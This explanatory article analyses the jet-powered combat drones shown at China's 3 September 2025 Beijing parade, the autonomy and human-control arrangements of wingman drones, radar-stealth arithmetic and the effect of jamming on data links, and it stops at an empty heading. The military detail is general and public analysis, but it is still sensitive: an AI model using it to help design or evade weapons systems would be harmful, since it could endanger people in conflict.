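# China's autonomous combat drones at the September 2025 Beijing military parade

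## What happened in Beijing on 3 September 2025, and what are combat drones?

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in central Beijing to mark the 80th anniversary of its victory over Japan in the Second World War. The column of tanks and missiles that crossed Tiananmen Square included several jet-powered combat drones, which are uncrewed aircraft built to carry and use weapons. Some types were new to the public. The official commentary described some of the drones as wingmen that would fly and fight alongside piloted fighters. Trucks carried the combat drones across the square, and all the aircraft that flew overhead had crews.

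On 12 April 2026 the New York Times published an article about the global race to develop AI-powered autonomous weapons and how countries are bringing them into warfare, according to *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The drones in Beijing are relevant to that race because the United States is also developing wingman drones.

### The parade and its purposes

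The ceremony began at 9 a.m. with an 80-gun salute. Xi Jinping, China's president and the chairman of the commission that commands its armed forces, gave a speech and reviewed the troops. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, stood beside Xi on the rostrum above the square. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China holds massive parade to mark 80th anniversary of WWII victory* (2025) that the parade lasted 70 minutes and included more than 10,000 soldiers, over 100 aircraft and hundreds of ground weapons. China had last marked the victory with a parade in 2015.

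The guests attracted as much comment as the weapons. The three leaders had never before attended the same event, according to *China's Xi displays military might and global ambitions at elaborate parade* (2025), a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public. Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* counted 26 foreign leaders. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, was the only one who led a country in the European Union and NATO.

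The drones travelled with the vehicles in the ground column, which was separate from the flypast. According to *神剑翘首气如虹 英模执锐谱新传* (2025), in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, helicopters with flags came first, followed by marching troops, the vehicles and then the remaining aircraft. In its Chinese text on the "airborne unmanned combat formation", Xinhua (2025) counted seven kinds of equipment in the group, including a ship-based helicopter drone, and named a navy regiment and an air force regiment as its core. For the flypast, Xinhua (2025) listed radar planes, fighters, tankers, bombers, transports and trainers, all of them piloted types. On the day of the parade, The Aviationist noted in *China’s New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025) that nobody had yet spotted most of the new drones in the air.

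The official themes of the occasion were remembrance and peace, and Xi called on nations to "eliminate the root cause of war". In the same speech he told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to become a world-class force and to safeguard the country's sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity. That last demand covers Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and has never ruled out taking by force.

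Outside China, most analysts read the parade as a deterrent. Ja Ian Chong, a professor at the National University of Singapore, told NPR that Beijing wanted to look powerful enough to discourage the United States from giving more support to Taiwan and Japan. Asia Society reached much the same conclusion, and also saw the parade as a large advertisement for Chinese arms, aimed at buyers who no longer want Russian weapons or cannot get Western ones. Exner, in *Parsing China’s Military Parade*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute in Washington, lists justifying government policy to the Chinese public among the aims. Kumar and Rawat, in *China’s Military Parade 2025*, written for the Observer Research Foundation in India, point out that such parades have long reinforced the Communist Party's authority over the military. *PLA’s New-Quality Forces*, by the US Department of the Air Force's China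 Aerospace Studies Institute, counts this as the 17th military parade since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949.

Deterrence depends on the audience believing in the weapons, so parade organisers have an incentive to make the hardware look finished. Two weeks before the parade, Major General Wu Zeke, a deputy director of the office running it, said that all the equipment on display would be Chinese-made and in active service. In *The Rapid Evolution of China’s Air Power*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Aita (2025) relied partly on that statement to argue that one new stealth drone was probably already entering mass production. Aita added that the broader conclusion, that the PLA was rapidly preparing such drones for use, required taking the Chinese explanations at face value. Asia Society analysts were more sceptical. They called the parade "more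 performative than an actual showcase of battlefield capabilities" and thought it uncertain how widely the PLA had deployed the new weapons.

Caution is the better starting point for the drones. A spectator can judge the rough size and shape of an aircraft on a truck, but not its range, its visibility to radar or the quality of its software. Software accounts for much of the difference between a wingman and earlier drones. The organisers also left out China's newest fighter prototypes, which analysts call the J-36 and J-50 and which have reportedly been in testing since 2024.

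### Remotely piloted drones, combat drones and wingmen

The most familiar military drones are remotely piloted. An operator in a control station, often far from the fighting, steers the aircraft over a data link, a radio connection that carries commands to the drone and sensor data back. In the state-run Global Times article *闻所未闻!多型开创性无人机亮相阅兵场* (Fan and Liu, 2025), the military commentator Zhang Xuefeng said that most of the attack drones China had shown before 2025 were remotely piloted and struck ground targets.

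A combat drone, which militaries call an uncrewed combat aerial vehicle (UCAV), is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and can use them. The term applies whether a person pilots the aircraft remotely or a computer flies its whole route.

Remote piloting works reasonably well for a slow aircraft circling above a ground target. Zhang thinks it would fail in a fight between aircraft, where the situation changes too quickly for people in the rear to manage everything. A drone meant for air combat has to do far more on its own.

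A wingman drone is a combat drone designed to work with piloted fighters. The US Air Force calls it a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. The pilot of a nearby fighter or an operator elsewhere gives it tasks, and its software flies the aircraft. Zhang described the wingman as a sensor and weapons station outside the piloted aircraft. It can search for targets, carry extra missiles, jam the enemy's electronics, or pose as a piloted fighter.

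The first argument for buying such aircraft is cost. The US Air Force has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because combat aircraft are expensive to develop, buy and operate. Its officials have estimated that a wingman drone might cost roughly one-third as much as a piloted fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional plan for 1,000 of these drones, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. If the estimate holds, they would cost about as much as 333 additional fighters, and each of the 500 pilots would have two more aircraft carrying sensors or missiles in combat. Officials also expect savings after purchase, because crews could do much of their training virtually, so the drones would fly less and wear out more slowly. These are forecasts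 for aircraft that the Air Force had only begun to test, and military cost forecasts deserve some suspicion.

Commanders can also send drones ahead into airspace that enemy missiles cover without risking the life of a pilot on board. The U.S. Air Force, in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, describes the aircraft it wants as "affordable, risk-tolerant". These qualities are linked because even a drone at a third of the price of a fighter is expensive to lose deliberately, and one that becomes too expensive to risk loses much of its purpose.

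Each additional aircraft also gives the defender one more target to find, identify and shoot at. The Congressional Research Service lists overwhelming air defences and confusing enemy aircraft among the possible uses for such drones. Without a pilot on board, a drone can also turn as hard as its structure allows. Zhang puts the most that a fighter pilot can bear at about nine times the force of gravity.

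Chinese specialists give reasons very similar to those given by Americans. Fan and Liu cite experts who describe wingmen as a way to deal with a limited number of piloted aircraft and an ageing fleet, and who expect the pilot to become something like the commander of a small formation.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Autonomy, a word people use loosely, describes how much a combat drone does for itself. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines it in simple terms as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. The machine has to sense, decide and act. Sensors collect data and software interprets them, then a control system selects a response and the machine carries it out.

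The decision-making can be very crude. SIPRI's example of the simplest control system is a landmine, whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it is within a certain range. More elaborate systems use a model of their surroundings, such as a map, or choose actions to achieve a goal.

"Autonomous drone" is therefore a poor description. SIPRI's researchers consider it imprecise, and perhaps meaningless, to call a whole system autonomous, so they apply the term to separate functions instead. A combat drone's functions include taking off, navigating, keeping formation, searching for a target, choosing it and firing at it. Software may handle some of these alone while a person controls others, and the division can change during a mission. A drone that finds its own targets raises many more legal and ethical problems than one that finds its own way home.

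The American YFQ-44A, for example, is a prototype wingman drone built by the company Anduril. Janes, the defence publisher, reported a test flight in which an operator launched it by pressing a button. The aircraft then followed its mission plan, managed its own controls and throttle, and landed, all without anyone steering it from the ground with a stick.

The arrangement is different for weapons. In 2026 the same type of drone fired a real air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The drone performs the steps that follow that decision. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that it can carry out the weapon sequence autonomously within limits that the pilot has set.

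### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. For weapons, the usual American definitions come from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For a combat drone, this means a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without further involvement from an operator. This last arrangement is attractive because it could work where the enemy has cut or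 jammed the data link, which would prevent a drone from receiving approval to attack.

These definitions depend on the person's role in targeting and hardly at all on the machine's sophistication. A guided missile that steers itself all the way to an aircraft still counts as having a human in the loop if a pilot chose the target.

People also use these terms for functions other than firing, which causes a lot of confusion. Anduril describes the operator of the YFQ-44A as "on the loop", which is accurate for flying because the operator monitors the aircraft and can step in. For firing, the Air Force says the operator is in the loop. Both descriptions are true of the same drone on the same mission, and someone who hears only the first could easily conclude that the aircraft fires on its own.

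The person who approves the shot also does not have to be the pilot flying alongside. In a test described by Boeing (2025), an MQ-28 drone flew in formation with an Australian fighter, whose sensors found and tracked a target. The drone adjusted its own position, and an operator aboard a third aircraft, a radar plane, gave it permission to fire. The drone then destroyed the target, another uncrewed aircraft.

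Chinese descriptions of the parade drones also need careful reading. Xinhua credited them with *zizhu xietong*, "autonomous coordination". The English-language commentary that The Aviationist quoted described this as an ability to "automatically coordinate". Both wordings cover only one function, how aircraft coordinate their actions with each other. Zhang went further and told the Global Times that the shape of the air-to-air combat drones revealed a high degree of autonomy. A drone's shape is hardly any evidence about its software, though it can be good evidence about stealth or manoeuvrability. Xinhua's account of the formation leaves out who would approve a shot.

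## Which drones were shown, and what do their shapes reveal?

As far as outsiders can tell, the parade column included seven types of uncrewed aircraft: a naval flying wing called the GJ-21, an armed reconnaissance drone of the Wing Loong kind, two small wingman drones, two large tailless drones that analysts call Type A and Type B, and a shipborne helicopter. China did not publicly name the wingmen or the tailless drones, and the sizes in circulation are outsiders' estimates. The evidence is mostly photographs, video and satellite images.

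### Counting and naming the aircraft

Published counts of the new drones differ. Kadidal (2025) counted seven new types in the Janes feature *China accelerates air combat modernisation* but did not list them. Chen reported two new combat drones and two wingmen in Aviation Week's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade*. The defence news site The War Zone (TWZ) counted "at least five" new designs in *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025).

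The figures from Janes and Aviation Week are compatible. Chen's four are the jets with no known predecessor in service. The picture with Chen's article shows six aircraft on trucks, with the flying wing and the Wing Loong type in the centre of the column and the two wingmen and the two larger drones on either side behind them. The helicopter, which closed the formation according to Fan and Liu, brings the total to seven, matching Xinhua's description. Kadidal probably counted the same seven but doesn't list them.

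The War Zone's figure seems to date from before the parade. In June 2025 a satellite photographed the parade training base at Yangfang, outside Beijing, and TWZ's *China’s New Drone Wingmen Look Set For Military Parade Unveiling* (2025) identified five covered airframes that matched no known Chinese type. Only four unfamiliar jets appeared in the parade. The organisers may have dropped a design. Kadidal reports that another drone, the GJ-X, was brought to the city for the parade but did not appear in it. Or analysts may have misread a shape under a tarpaulin in a low-resolution image.

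The names are more confusing than the numbers because each source labels the aircraft differently. Kadidal calls the four new jets CCA 1 to CCA 4, with Type A as CCA 3 and Type B as CCA 4. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2025) extends the letters to the small wingmen, calling them Types C and D. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* uses Types A to E and reports that Type C was missing, but describes five designs on display. "Type C" can therefore mean either a small wingman or an absent aircraft, depending on the source.

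Sources disagree even about the serial numbers painted on two of the drones, so wing shape is a safer way to identify them. The Aviationist gives 53431 to the small drone with swept wings and 53432 to the one with diamond-shaped wings, while Kadidal gives 53431 to the diamond-winged aircraft.

In the table, V marks a feature visible in images, E an outside estimate, G a guess from shape or resemblance, and S a statement from Chinese officials, state media or the parade commentary. A dash means the analysts discussed here offer no useful evidence about that feature.

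| Aircraft | Size | Wing and tail | Intake and engine | Sensors | Weapons | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-21, naval version of the GJ-11 | 11.6 m long, 14 m span (E, for the GJ-11) | Folding flying wing, no tail (V) | Top intake (V, on the GJ-11); one turbofan (E) | Window under nose (V, on the GJ-11) | Two belly bays (V, on the GJ-11) | Reconnaissance and strike from ships (S) |
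| Wing Loong type | – | Resembles the Wing Loong family (V) | – | – | Under the wings (G) | Reconnaissance and strike (S) |
| Swept-wing wingman | 9–12 m long (G) | Swept wing, V-tail (V) | Long top intake (V); one engine (E) | – | Internal bay, perhaps at the side (G) | Wingman (S); missile carrier (G) |
| Diamond-wing wingman | 9–12 m long (G) | Diamond wing, V-tail (V) | Wide top intake (V); one engine (E) | – | Internal bay (G) | Wingman (S) |
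| Type A, 53636 | Almost 13 m span, shorter than Type B (E) | Lambda wing, no tail (V) | Side intakes, one round nozzle (V) | No chin sensor (V) | Internal bay (E) | Air combat (S) |
| Type B, 53536 | 18 m long, 11.7 m span (E) | Diamond wing, no tail (V) | Side intakes, one serrated nozzle (V) | Chin sensor, laser warning sensors (V) | Large belly bay (E) | Air combat (S) |
| Shipborne helicopter | – | Two intermeshing rotors (G) | – | – | – | Reconnaissance, attack, transport (G) |

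### How shape changes detection range

A stealth aircraft still returns a radar echo, but the radar has to be closer to distinguish it from noise. Engineers measure the echo's strength by the radar cross-section, written σ, which is the area of an imaginary reflector that would return the same signal. It depends on the aircraft's shape and materials, the radar's direction and frequency, and, less than one might expect, the aircraft's size.

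A radar pulse spreads out as it travels. By the time it reaches an aircraft at distance R, its intensity has fallen in proportion to R², and the echo weakens by R² again on the way back. The returning signal is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴. Since a given radar needs some minimum signal to register a target, its detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section:

R₂ / R₁ = (σ₂ / σ₁)^(1/4)

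Suppose a radar detects an ordinary fighter at 300 km. Detection range scales with the fourth root of radar cross-section, so the same radar would detect a stealth aircraft with one ten-thousandth of the fighter's cross-section at a tenth of the range, or 30 km. At 900 km/h, the stealth aircraft would cover its 30 km in two minutes, while the fighter would take 20 minutes to cover 300 km.

Modest reductions in radar cross-section do little to shorten detection range. Halving the cross-section in this example only cuts the range to 252 km, and removing 90 per cent of it still leaves 169 km. One neglected part can also cancel most of the reduction. If the designers cut the echo from the rest of the airframe 10,000-fold but leave a fin that returns one-hundredth of the original signal, the radar detects the aircraft at about 95 km. They therefore have to reduce the echoes from the tail, intake,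 exhaust, sensors and weapons together, and most of those parts are visible in a photograph.

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any Chinese drone. The formula also compares aircraft as seen by one radar from one direction. An aircraft that is hard to detect from the front may be much easier to detect from the side, or with a radar that uses longer wavelengths.

### The GJ-21 flying wing

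The flying wing is the best understood of the seven because China had already paraded the land-based drone it derives from, the GJ-11, in 2019. Several reports in September 2025 also called the new aircraft a GJ-11. But its airframes carried the numbers 21 and 22, and at least one had clear navy markings, according to posts by the analyst Andreas Rupprecht collected by The Aviationist (2025). Observers had called the naval version the GJ-11H and then the GJ-11J. Chinese state media now call it the GJ-21 and date its debut to the parade, as in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026).

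Kadidal and Plunkett, in *China's Type 076 Sichuan takes on GJ-21 UCAV mock-up*, describe folding wings and a tail hook as naval additions to the GJ-21. The folding wings save space on a crowded ship, and the hook catches a cable on deck to stop the aircraft after landing. The GJ-21 is designed to take off by catapult. Analysts expected it to operate from the *Sichuan*, a new amphibious assault ship.

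The GJ-11 is a flying wing, so it has no separate tail. On an ordinary aircraft, the upright fin is a large, fairly flat panel that reflects radar well from the side, and the corner where it meets a horizontal surface at a right angle can return a strong echo over a wide range of directions. The GJ-11's air intake is on top of the fuselage, so the body shields the highly reflective metal blades at the front of the engine from radars below. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) describes close-up footage that shows the rear flattened around the exhaust.

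An intake on top is a drawback in hard manoeuvres, because the front of the aircraft can block or disturb the engine's air supply when the nose points sharply upwards. The layout suits an aircraft that flies steadily towards a target better than one that has to turn hard against a fighter.

Weapons bays are easier to confirm on the GJ-11 than on its naval version, the GJ-21. At the Zhuhai airshow in 2021, Global Times reporters saw the GJ-11 with its two belly bays open and several guided bombs in each. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the load at two tons. The Aviationist could not find any bay outlines in the first clear photograph of a GJ-21 in flight, but the image may not have been sharp enough to show closed doors.

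The GJ-11 also has a sensor window under its nose. Zhang Xuefeng, who commented on the parade drones in September 2025, later said that such sensors typically combine a visible-light camera, an infrared camera and a laser that can guide bombs onto a target. The aircraft's internal bays and probable laser suggest that it is designed mainly to attack ground and sea targets.

Estimates of its weight are much less consistent. Zhang put the take-off weight at more than 10 tons. Grey Dynamics' *GJ-11*, which draws on a military reference database and open sources, lists a maximum of 20,215 kg and an empty weight of 6,350 kg. If both figures and the two-ton weapons load were correct, almost 12 tonnes would remain for fuel, or about 59 per cent of the maximum weight. That is a lot for an aircraft less than 12 m long, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. Weight estimates for the newer drones deserve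 little confidence when those for a drone known since 2019 are this uncertain.

### The reconnaissance drone and the helicopter

The reconnaissance and strike drone attracted little comment. The Aviationist compared it to the Wing Loong series, Chinese drones that fly for long periods at medium altitude, watching the ground and attacking targets there. Wing Loong drones carry weapons under their wings, which makes them easier to see on radar, so stealth was evidently not the priority.

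The official description called the aircraft new without naming the model. One candidate is the GJ-3A, an enlarged relative of the Wing Loong. In Liang (2026), *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut*, the magazine editor Wang Yanan estimated its maximum take-off weight at more than 6 tons and its payload at more than 2 tons. But state media date the GJ-3A's first public appearance to August 2026, eleven months after the parade, so the drone on the truck was a different model unless that date is wrong.

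TWZ's *Glimpses Of China’s New Air Combat Drones Emerge Ahead Of Massive Military Parade* suggests, based on rehearsal images, that the helicopter has two intermeshing rotors, a rare arrangement. The rotors stand side by side, tilt slightly outwards and turn in opposite directions, timed so that their blades never collide. Each rotor cancels the other's twisting force, so such a helicopter needs no tail rotor and can be short enough to fit on a small ship.

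Outsiders disagree about what the helicopter is for. One observer quoted by TWZ thought its large fuselage would suit transport. Inside Unmanned Systems described it as a compact helicopter for reconnaissance and attack, and compared it to the US Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, told Fan and Liu that it could do almost anything a naval helicopter does, including early warning, anti-submarine work, rescue and transport. Any helicopter of suitable size could be used for these tasks, so his list gives little indication of what the PLA plans for this one.

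### The two small wingmen

Both small wingmen have a V-tail and an air intake on top, and Kadidal judges that each has a single engine and an internal weapons bay. A V-tail replaces the upright fin and horizontal tail with two slanted surfaces, which deflect much of a radar beam from the side away from its source. In Liang (2026), *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, the commentator Zhang Junshe called this a compromise, since removing the tail would reduce the radar echo further but make the aircraft harder to control. Zhang also pointed out that an intake on top leaves room in the fuselage for weapons and landing gear, and is less likely to suck up stones from a runway.

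The swept-wing drone is the thicker of the two. Its intake casing runs nearly the length of the aircraft, and a small exhaust sits between the tail surfaces. The Aviationist guessed from its apparently large internal volume and a possible bay door on its side that it was a "missile truck", which would carry many missiles and fire them at targets found by other aircraft. The shape would suit that role, but the inside of the fuselage can't be seen and could just as well hold fuel or electronic equipment.

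Most observers compare this drone to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, made by the American company Kratos, or to the FH-97, a Chinese design that resembles the Valkyrie. Aita identified a drone of this shape as a redesigned FH-97 and also thought it closely resembled the American YFQ-42. The Aviationist thought it differed significantly from the FH-97 models that China had exhibited. Newdick (2026) reports in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* that a new version, the FH-97A, had two engine nozzles when it arrived at Zhuhai in late 2026. Kadidal counted one engine on the parade drone, which weakens the case that the two are the same aircraft. Newdick considers the identification unproven.

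The diamond-winged drone clearly resembles fewer known aircraft. Its nose is longer, thinner and sharper, its exhaust is a narrow slit, and its intake sits further back. The Aviationist noticed a slight rise in the fuselage below the intake, which may steer slow air away from the engine, but could not see any weapons bay doors.

Zhang Xuefeng said that some of the wingmen on display suited long cruises below the speed of sound while others were fast and manoeuvrable. He did not say which were which, so matching the thick fuselage with endurance and the sharp nose with speed is an inference, though a natural one.

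The rough sizes in the table come from the June satellite image, in which TWZ measured the five covered airframes at about 9 to 12 m long and 6 to 11 m across. Only one of the five appeared to have an ordinary wing and tail. If the diamond-winged drone was there too, the cover must have hidden its tail.

### Type A and Type B

Type A and Type B look much more like piloted fighters without cockpits. The English commentary called them "unmanned air domination planes", and the Chinese term translates roughly as "uncrewed aircraft for gaining control of the air". Each has a single jet engine, an intake on either side of the fuselage and no tail.

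Types A and B differ mainly in their wings. Type B has a broad, roughly diamond-shaped wing with cropped tips and two large control surfaces along the rear edge of each side. Type A has a slimmer body and a lambda wing, named for the kink in the rear edge that makes each half look something like the Greek letter λ. Some accounts call Type A the smaller aircraft, which may be because it is shorter, though it has the wider wingspan.

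Without tails, the two aircraft need another way to keep their noses pointing forwards. Kadidal saw wingtips on both that pivot as a whole. The flight computer can move one tip to add drag on that side and turn the nose, much as a rower turns a boat by dragging one oar. The computer has to make these corrections continually.

The photographs do not support Fu's argument that the tailless layout showed China had solved this control problem, since an aircraft on a truck needs no flight control. They also do not support Fu's claim that the layout gave stealth from every direction and at every frequency, since the exposed round engine nozzles would increase the radar echo from behind.

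The intakes are better evidence of the designers' intent. A fast jet has to keep the slow, turbulent air along its skin out of the engine. Type B does this with a smooth bump in front of each intake, as the American F-35 does. Type A has sharply angled intakes with plates that separate out the slow air. TWZ reads Type B's intakes as pointing "outright" to supersonic speed. That reading is reasonable because the drone also appears to have an adjustable nozzle for an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. Side intakes also tend to receive steadier air in a hard turn than an intake on top. Together, these features suggest a design for air combat, though the actual speed is unknown.

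Type B's nozzle has a saw-toothed edge. A straight edge would concentrate its radar echo in one direction, but the angled teeth send much of it elsewhere. TWZ notes that this helps only against radars in certain frequency bands and regards the round nozzle as a compromise between stealth, performance, weight and cost. A flatter nozzle could follow, since the GJ-11 also became stealthier in a later redesign. Inside Unmanned Systems suggested that the nozzle might also swivel to help steer the aircraft, but this is a guess, because a toothed edge does not require a swivelling nozzle.

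Type B has a prominent sensor housing under its nose, similar to those on the F-35 and China's J-20 and J-35 fighters. Such sensors detect light and heat, so an aircraft can search for others without using radar, which might reveal its position. TWZ took the housing as a sign of fighter missions, but The Aviationist pointed out that this kind of sensor can also aim weapons at the ground, so it does not establish the drone's role. Kadidal also identified laser warning sensors on the outer sides of the intakes, which would detect a laser aimed at the drone.

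Type A has no sensor housing under the nose. It may rely on other aircraft to find targets, or it may carry a radar inside the nose, where photographs would not show it.

Large panels under Type B suggest a roomy weapons bay, and Kadidal thinks Type A has an internal bay too. An aircraft designed for stealth needs one because missiles under the wings would produce strong radar echoes. Features on Type A's sides might indicate further bays, but could equally be covers for landing gear or equipment.

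Type A may also have a naval role. Kadidal and Inside Unmanned Systems both noticed lines in its wings that could be folding joints, although a pivoting wingtip would also leave a line across the wing. But Kadidal found no tail hook and none of the twin wheels or strengthened landing gear that carrier aircraft normally have. For now, the missing equipment is stronger evidence against a naval role than the lines are for one.

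TWZ concluded that the pair were closer to uncrewed fighters than to cheap wingmen, because their size and complexity made them less affordable. It also said they might be competing designs for the same job. Either might still fly with piloted aircraft, since a drone built to fight alone could also accept tasks from a nearby pilot.

### How big is Type B?

After the parade, an observer on X posted a rough comparison from satellite images, credited to another user, and concluded that Type A and Type B were similar in size to the J-10, a single-engine Chinese fighter. TWZ repeated the comparison for Type B. Kadidal estimated dimensions of about 18 m by 11.7 m, which are also fighter-sized.

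To estimate an aircraft's length from an image, analysts usually count the pixels from nose to tail and multiply by the distance each pixel covers on the ground, or compare the aircraft with something of known length in the same image. For the June photograph, the analyst Rick Joe used the display trucks, which are 12.5 m long, for scale. Blurred edges limit the accuracy. If each pixel covered half a metre, an error of one pixel at each end would change the estimated length of an 18 m aircraft by up to a metre, or about 6 per cent. Shadows and covers can cause larger errors.

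TWZ had earlier measured a similar airframe, photographed at an aircraft factory in Shenyang on 1 January 2025, at about 15 m. If it was the same design, the two estimates differ by three metres. Both are well above the 9 to 12 m measured for the covered drones at Yangfang, which suggests that Type B was not among them or that those measurements were inaccurate.

The estimate of Type B's weight has a much weaker basis. The Aviationist reported a maximum take-off weight of more than 15 tons, citing Hurin, a pseudonymous observer of the Chinese military on X. Hurin also suggested that the engine was a WS-10 or a WS-15, which are engines for piloted fighters. The article gave no calculation, and an engine hidden inside the fuselage is hard to identify from its nozzle.

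Fifteen tons is plausible for a jet as large as a J-10, but the figure is best treated as one person's guess because length is a poor guide to weight. For aircraft with the same proportions and density, weight increases with the cube of length, so a 6 per cent error in length becomes an error of about 18 per cent in weight. A drone also has no cockpit, ejection seat or life-support equipment, and outsiders do not know how much extra fuel it carries in their place.

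### What photographs cannot show

Even a perfect photograph would leave the radar cross-section uncertain. Some coatings and structural materials absorb part of a radar wave and turn it into heat, and they can look like ordinary grey paint. Song Zhongping, a Chinese commentator, told the Global Times that the GJ-11 has such coatings. That is likely for a stealth aircraft, but the footage could not show how well they work or how they hold up in sea air. Outsiders also cannot see how the engine duct curves or what lies behind the skin. Measuring the radar cross-section properly requires radar readings from many angles.

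The drones' shapes reveal even less about their software, as Inside Unmanned Systems also noted. TWZ could not say whether a fighter pilot or a ground station would control Type B, or how much it would do on its own.

The data link is just as hard to assess. A stealth aircraft's antennas usually sit flush with its skin, and even a visible antenna would not show how much data the link can carry, how far it reaches or whether it can withstand jamming.

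## How would a drone fight alongside a piloted fighter?

American officers have publicly described how these missions would work in much more detail than Chinese officers have.

### One mission, from planning to landing

To drive enemy fighters away from a stretch of sea, an air force would start by planning the mission in a command centre. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, describes the planning cycle that American forces use. Staff officers match targets with aircraft and weapons, then publish an air tasking order, a daily schedule of missions. For a drone, this cycle would also determine which sensors and weapons the ground crew loads.

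The drone takes off, plans its route and fuel, and flies to a patrol point, where it circles at a set altitude. In the US Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans at Air Combat Command, counted these among the easier jobs for software. The drone can take off from a different airfield than the fighter. Aircraft from different bases already meet in the air before a mission, and Air Force officers expect drones to do the same, according to *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), an Air & Space Forces Association panel transcript.

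The drone runs two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and safe. Mission autonomy software determines how the aircraft carries out its task, filling roughly the role of a pilot's tactical training. The US Air Force buys the two separately so it can change tactics without proving again that the aircraft flies safely. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's during a single flight.

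When the fighter arrives, its pilot takes what Jobe called "custody" of the drone, meaning the right to give it orders. The pilot might tell it to keep formation or to search an area ahead. The mission software then calculates the heading, speed and height, and keeps the drone clear of other aircraft. Custody can pass to someone else later. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit working out how to use these drones, told the panel that dozens of people might deal with one drone during a mission.

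The drone's replies over the data link show whether it has received an order and is doing what the pilot meant. The drone also sends back sensor data. Raw radar data or video takes up a lot of the link's capacity, and someone has to interpret it. Sending only a target's position, speed and probable identity uses less capacity and gives the pilot less to read, but the pilot then relies on the drone's software to identify the target correctly.

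Under the American plan, when the drone finds an aircraft that appears hostile, the pilot selects it as a target and consents to the attack, and the drone then moves into position and fires. The officers at the 2022 briefing had not settled how the pilot would give consent. Jobe expected a button in the cockpit or a mark on a screen. He also thought that some uses of jamming might need consent, since they could do as much harm as a missile if they went wrong.

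The command centre may also want to use the drone elsewhere. In a CSIS scenario, F-35 fighters and drones are hunting enemy aircraft when the command centre learns that another enemy squadron is heading for a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away. The commander could send the drones to protect it, leaving the F-35s to continue at greater risk. Because the command centre sees more of the battle but the pilot sees nearby changes sooner, CSIS argues that the pilot should control the drones in missions that demand quick adjustments, and the command centre should control them in missions that depend on concentrating forces.

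The drone flies home by itself, and on that flight predictability matters more than cleverness. Jensen gave the example of a strike by 150 aircraft, in which every crew has to trust that the drones will stay at their assigned heights. After landing, a human wingman can explain a bad turn, but software engineers have to search a drone's records, which is too slow for a pilots' debriefing. Jensen would like to ask a large language model what the drone did and why, although the model could produce a convincing explanation that is wrong.

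### When jamming cuts the link

A jammer transmits on the frequencies the data link uses, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. It may block the link completely or only slow it down. If two aircraft are closing at 1,800 km/h, they get 5 km closer during a ten-second delay, so a message about their positions is out of date when it arrives.

Keeping the controller close is one defence against an enemy cutting the drone off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* (2025) reported that Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the US Air Force's director of force design, thought a pilot in a nearby aircraft made this less likely. Distance matters because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. With the same equipment and a clear path, a controller 80 km away delivers 25 times as much power to the drone as one 400 km away.

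The drone may be flying towards an enemy jammer. If it goes from 160 km to 80 km from the jammer while the fighter stays the same distance behind the drone, the jamming becomes four times as strong but the pilot's signal gets no stronger. A directional antenna helps by favouring signals from the fighter's direction. The pilot could also transmit less often, which gives the enemy fewer chances to locate the fighter, but then the drone has to operate for longer without new orders.

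Once the link fails, the drone needs instructions given beforehand. It could finish its current task, circle until contact returns, or go home. None of these is always safe. A drone that stops jamming and turns back may expose the aircraft it was covering, and one that continues its task may be carrying out an order its controller is trying to cancel.

A drone waiting for approval to fire can scout, act as a decoy or leave. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, jamming is unlikely to disable an advanced drone that has good plans for losing contact, but it could still interrupt video and new instructions from people. For a drone carrying missiles, that interruption could make the mission fail.

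### What the drone would do in the fight

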